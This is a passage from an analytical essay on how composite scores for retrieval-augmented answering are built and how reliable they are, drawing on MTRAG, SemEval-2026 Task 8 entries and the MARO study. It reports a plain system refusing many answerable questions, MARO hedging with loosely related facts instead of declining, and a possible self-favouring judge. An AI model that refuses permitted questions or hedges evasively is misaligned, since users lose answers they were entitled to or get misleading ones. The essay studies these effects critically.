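The harmonic mean of the two accuracies selects the confidence prompt with the warning, whatever share of questions is unanswerable. If 7% of a company's questions were unanswerable, as in MTRAG, that prompt would handle 57% of all questions correctly, compared with 63% for the step-by-step prompt without the warning. The company might still prefer the more cautious prompt if wrong answers did enough harm, but the harmonic mean doesn't measure that harm.

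A prompt can also improve a composite score by changing the answers' style. One of the five instructions in RaguTeam's synthesised prompt tells the model to copy phrases and sentence structures verbatim from the source and to limit paraphrasing. RB_alg rewards such copying, and it had about half the effective weight in the team's winning entry. The instruction may also have made answers more faithful, but copied phrasing would raise RB_alg even if readers found it no more useful than a paraphrase. To separate the two effects, one could run the prompt with and without that instruction and ask readers to compare the answers.

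## How much of the score is error in its components?

A composite score can be wrong because a metric doesn't measure what people value, a judge misgrades a response or a question has the wrong label. Even without such faults, a different sample of questions would have given different averages. An error in the lowest component changes the harmonic mean more than an error of the same size in any other component.

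### Do the components match people's preferences?

Katsis and colleagues tested their metrics on 159 items from 20 MTRAG conversations. Three annotators per item saw unlabelled responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, along with the human reference answer. They rated each response from 1 to 4 for faithfulness, appropriateness, naturalness and completeness, and compared the responses in pairs.

The Spearman correlation with annotators' preferences was 0.33 for RB_llm, 0.24 for RB_alg and 0.01 for RL_F. The first two correlations could be lower for the models' own responses alone. They appear to include the reference answers, which annotators preferred and which score very well by design on any metric that compares a response with the reference.

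RL_F correlated well with the annotators' ratings of faithfulness, so it seems to measure faithfulness, but their overall preferences didn't depend on it. An evaluator may still want RL_F in the composite, since unsupported claims can do harm even when readers like the answer, but including it makes the composite a poorer guide to preference. If the three scores were unrelated to each other, the average of their standardised values would have a correlation with preference of about 0.33, no better than RB_llm alone. If each pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about 0.24. The harmonic mean doesn't favour the best predictor either, since RB_alg had more effective weight than RB_llm in RaguTeam's winning entry.

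The composite also exaggerates how far models are from the human references. On the 152 items that were at least partially answerable, annotators rated the references 3.8 on average and each model 3.6, a difference of about 7% of the scale. The harmonic mean of the three metrics is 0.90 for the references, 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama (recomputed from two-decimal scores). Most of that gap comes from RB_alg. The references score 0.87 on it, largely because they are compared with themselves, while the models score less than 0.50.

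The annotators' reported agreement of 87% to 96% is less impressive than it looks, because Katsis and colleagues counted three ratings as agreeing if at least two were the same and the third was within one point. Any three ratings made up of 3s and 4s meet that standard, and the average ratings were all between 3.5 and 4.0.

The study compared only two models, and the annotators liked them equally, so it can't show whether the composite ranks systems correctly. The composite might rank them better than the correlations suggest, because random errors on single responses average out over hundreds of questions. But Bondarenko and colleagues warn that a metric can agree well with people when a test includes very strong and very weak systems, and much less when the systems are close.

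### Choosing answers with a judge like the one that scores them

RaguTeam's own scoring gave its ensemble 0.82, and the organisers gave it 0.78:

| Scored by | RB_alg | RB_llm | RL_F | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaguTeam | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Organisers | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Substituting the organisers' RB_alg for the team's lowers the team's composite by 0.033 (recomputed from the rounded components). Substituting their RL_F alone lowers it by only 0.012, even though the team used GPT-4o-mini both to choose responses and to grade their faithfulness. A stricter LLM judge is unlikely to explain the drop in RB_alg, which uses one only at the gate, because it would have lowered RB_llm too, and RB_llm rose. The team doesn't explain the difference. The two scorers may have used different software versions or different sets of questions.

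Choosing responses with a judge inflates that judge's scores for them, even if the judge has no bias. Suppose seven responses are equally faithful and their scores differ only through random error. On average, the highest score will be about 1.35 standard deviations above the true value. A second judge with unrelated errors would not, on average, overrate the chosen response. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the second would overrate it by about 0.8 standard deviations on average.

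RaguTeam's judge was similar to the organisers'. On validation data, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the organisers' scores before gating and 0.95 after. By the team's own scoring, choosing responses with the judge instead of at random raised faithfulness on answerable questions by 0.076. The organisers didn't score the randomly chosen responses, so the share of this gain that remained under their judge is unknown. It would be a little over a third if they would have given those responses the same scores as the team did.

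A judge that favours its own answers could also distort the score. For MTRAG-UN, Rosenthal and colleagues changed the judge from GPT-4o-mini to gpt-oss-120b and found that agreement with human ratings stayed about the same or improved slightly. But gpt-oss-120b also has the highest composite score of the 13 models they tested, at 0.60, followed by Mistral Small at 0.57 (recomputed from two-decimal scores). Taking the median of several judges limits any favouritism in RB_llm. Recomputing the ranking without each model's scores for its own answers would show whether any remains.

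### Refusals and hedges

Katsis and colleagues found that the gate's judge was over 97% accurate, but they measured this on responses from the human evaluation, where only seven of the 159 questions were unanswerable. On MTRAG's 55 unanswerable questions, the human references averaged 0.87 after gating, so about seven references failed the gate. In each case, either the judge missed a refusal or the reference contained a partial answer, which counts as answering. RaguTeam's fixed refusal, "I don't have an answer", passed all 97 times. If its refusals had failed as often as the human references did, its composite would have been about 0.03 lower.

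*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) examines replies that are harder to classify. MARO is a RAG system that plans, searches, drafts and checks its answers to questions about Korean policy reports. The researchers compared it with a plain RAG system on 100 questions, ten of them unanswerable, running each system three times.

MARO never gave a clean refusal to an unanswerable question. In 24 of 30 cases it hedged, reporting that the evidence was missing and then offering related information. When asked for a city's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service, it replied that the figure wasn't in the documents and gave general bus subsidies from 2019 and 2020. The plain system refused in all 30 cases, but it also refused in 55 of 270 cases where the question was answerable. In nearly half of those 55, its search had found at least one of the relevant passages.

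An LLM judge's verdicts on whether these replies abstained matched human reviewers' verdicts in 45 of 80 cases, barely better than chance. A simple rule matched in 67 of 80. It counts a reply as a refusal if the reply contains a stock phrase meaning "cannot be confirmed" and is shorter than 400 characters. But the 80 verdicts cover only 20 replies, each judged by several reviewers. The rule also classified all ten of the plain system's replies as refusals and none of MARO's, so classifying replies by which system wrote them would have done as well. The rule needs testing on systems that sometimes refuse and sometimes hedge.

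How an evaluator classifies hedges can affect the score more than any choice of formula. Under MTRAGEval's gate, a hedge on an unanswerable question would probably score 0 on all three components, but it would score 1 on each if counted as a refusal. For a system that hedged on 80% of the contest's 97 unanswerable questions, that difference would change every component by about 0.18.

The choice of questions reversed some comparisons in *MARO*. On the 90 answerable questions, two simplified versions of the system scored about 0.10 higher for correctness (on a scale from 0 to 2) than the plain one. On all 100 questions they scored 0.04 and 0.01 lower, because the plain system's refusals earned full credit on the other ten. But all four 95% intervals include zero, so Khoeurn and colleagues can't say which system is better on either set.

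### Labels that get worse as search gets better

When each system finds its own passages, the evaluator needs to know whether those passages contain the answer. Checking them all by hand is impractical, so evaluators often assume the answer is missing if none of them is one that annotators marked as relevant.

In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) tested this shortcut with four search methods on 858 questions from conversations. An LLM judge read each set of passages and decided whether it supported the reference answer. The shortcut's precision, meaning the share of sets it labeled insufficient that really were, was 0.68 with the weakest search method and 0.10 with the strongest. In a blind check by a different model, precision fell from 0.70 to 0.21. On MTRAG, where annotators had marked the passages during live conversations, it fell from 0.72 to 0.50.

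Better search methods often find the answer in passages that nobody marked as relevant. For example, one user asked why glucose meters don't detect other sugars. The search returned a passage explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only with glucose, but the benchmark listed that passage as irrelevant. To check that such passages contain the answers, Kochergin and Konovalov gave them to a small model. It answered 62–67% of the questions correctly with the passages and 1% without any.

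Precision fell partly because fewer sets lacked the answer with the strongest search (42 of 858) than with the weakest (386), so false alarms make up more of what the shortcut flags. But the label also became less informative. The share of insufficient sets it caught, minus the share of sufficient sets it wrongly flagged, fell from 0.52 to 0.15.

A harmonic mean can turn this labelling error into a very low score. A perfect system would answer whenever its passages contain the answer and decline whenever they don't. Leaving aside passage sets that partly support the answer, its accuracy on the questions the shortcut labels unanswerable would equal the label's precision. If its accuracy on the other questions were 1, its harmonic mean would fall from 0.81 with the weakest search to 0.18 with the strongest, even though it makes no mistakes in either case.

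MTRAGEval avoids the shortcut by labelling each question once, whatever passages a system finds, but this causes different errors in Task C. A system that finds an answer the annotators missed gets 0 for giving it. Kochergin and Konovalov cite the organisers' report of one "unanswerable" question for which 27 systems found relevant passages. If a system's search fails on an answerable question, "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess may score above 0.

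### How errors in the components combine

The standard error of an average is roughly how far it would typically move if the evaluator drew a new sample of questions. A small error in component i changes the harmonic mean H by that error times the component's effective weight, gᵢ. Squaring the total change and averaging over samples gives the approximate standard error of H:

SE(H)² ≈ Σ gᵢ²sᵢ² + 2 Σ gᵢgⱼrᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

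Here sᵢ is the standard error of component i and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of components i and j. The second sum covers each pair once.

The scores in *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* give a composite of 0.324. Suppose each component has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors are independent:

| Component | Score | Effective weight | Effect of a 0.02 error | Share of the composite's variance |
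|---|---|---|---|---|
| RB_alg | 0.2488 | 0.57 | 0.011 | 57% |
| RL_F | 0.2703 | 0.48 | 0.010 | 41% |
| RB_llm | 0.6508 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 1% |

Nearly all the uncertainty in the composite comes from its two low-scoring components. Halving the error in RB_alg would remove about 43% of the variance, while making the LLM judge's ratings more precise would barely reduce it. The composite's standard error is 0.015, compared with 0.012 for the arithmetic mean.

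The errors are unlikely to be independent, because all three components use the same responses and pass through the same gate. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the standard error would rise to 0.023.

Questions from the same conversation are not independent, since they share a topic and often the same documents. If scores within a conversation had a correlation of 0.1, MTRAG's average of 7.7 questions per conversation would make each standard error about 29% larger than one calculated as if the questions were independent.

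Resampling whole conversations deals with both problems. To compare two systems on MTRAG, an evaluator draws 110 conversations at random from the original 110, allowing repeats, then recomputes both composites from every response in the drawn conversations and records the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. Each draw keeps a response's three scores together and a conversation's questions together. Both systems are scored on the same conversations, so a draw of unusually hard ones affects both.

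In Kochergin and Konovalov's study, resampling conversations instead of questions moved the ends of the intervals by up to 0.03. The choice would make no difference in the MTRAGEval contest if each test question comes from a separate conversation, as in MTRAG-UN.

Resampling doesn't capture variation between runs of the same system. The difference in correctness between MARO and the plain system was 0.150 in MARO's favor on the first run, 0.000 on the second and 0.030 on the third. MTRAGEval scored one run per team.

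### Which gaps could disappear?

The published reports don't give the response-level scores needed for resampling, so the 95% margins below are rough estimates for the difference between two composites. They are based on three assumptions: each component has a standard deviation of 0.3 across responses, the three components' errors move together, and two systems' scores on the same question have a correlation of 0.5.

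| Comparison | Gap | Questions | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaguTeam's ensemble and GLM-4.6, answerable questions | 0.003 | 285 | 0.04 |
| GLM-4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, all question types | 0.01 | 429–507 | 0.03 |
| Second and joint sixth place in IBM's Task C example | 0.02 | 426 | 0.03 |
| RaguTeam's synthesised prompt and bare prompt | 0.036 | 96 | 0.06 |
| RaguTeam's synthesised prompt and revised prompt | 0.109 | 96 | 0.06 |
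| RaguTeam and the best baseline in Task B | 0.144 | 429 | 0.03 |

Chance could account for the first four gaps but probably not the last two. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the margins would shrink by a third, and the prompt gain of 0.036 would still be within its margin. In the contest's Task C, the top 15 entries were on average only 0.004 apart, so the order of neighbouring teams means little. The order of the models in third to eleventh place in Rosenthal and colleagues' results also means little, because their recomputed composites all lie between 0.51 and 0.55.

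Adding questions would shrink these margins but would not reduce the judges' errors. If the gate's judge mistook 3% of RaguTeam's responses for refusals, and all of these were answers to answerable questions, the composite would fall by about 0.02. Khoeurn and colleagues found an effect of the same size when a judge graded 100 identical answers with and without the record of MARO's checking step. Five grades changed, all of them higher with the record. The average for answerable questions was 1.544 with the record and 1.500 without it, a difference of 0.02 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That is twice the gap between GLM-4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.
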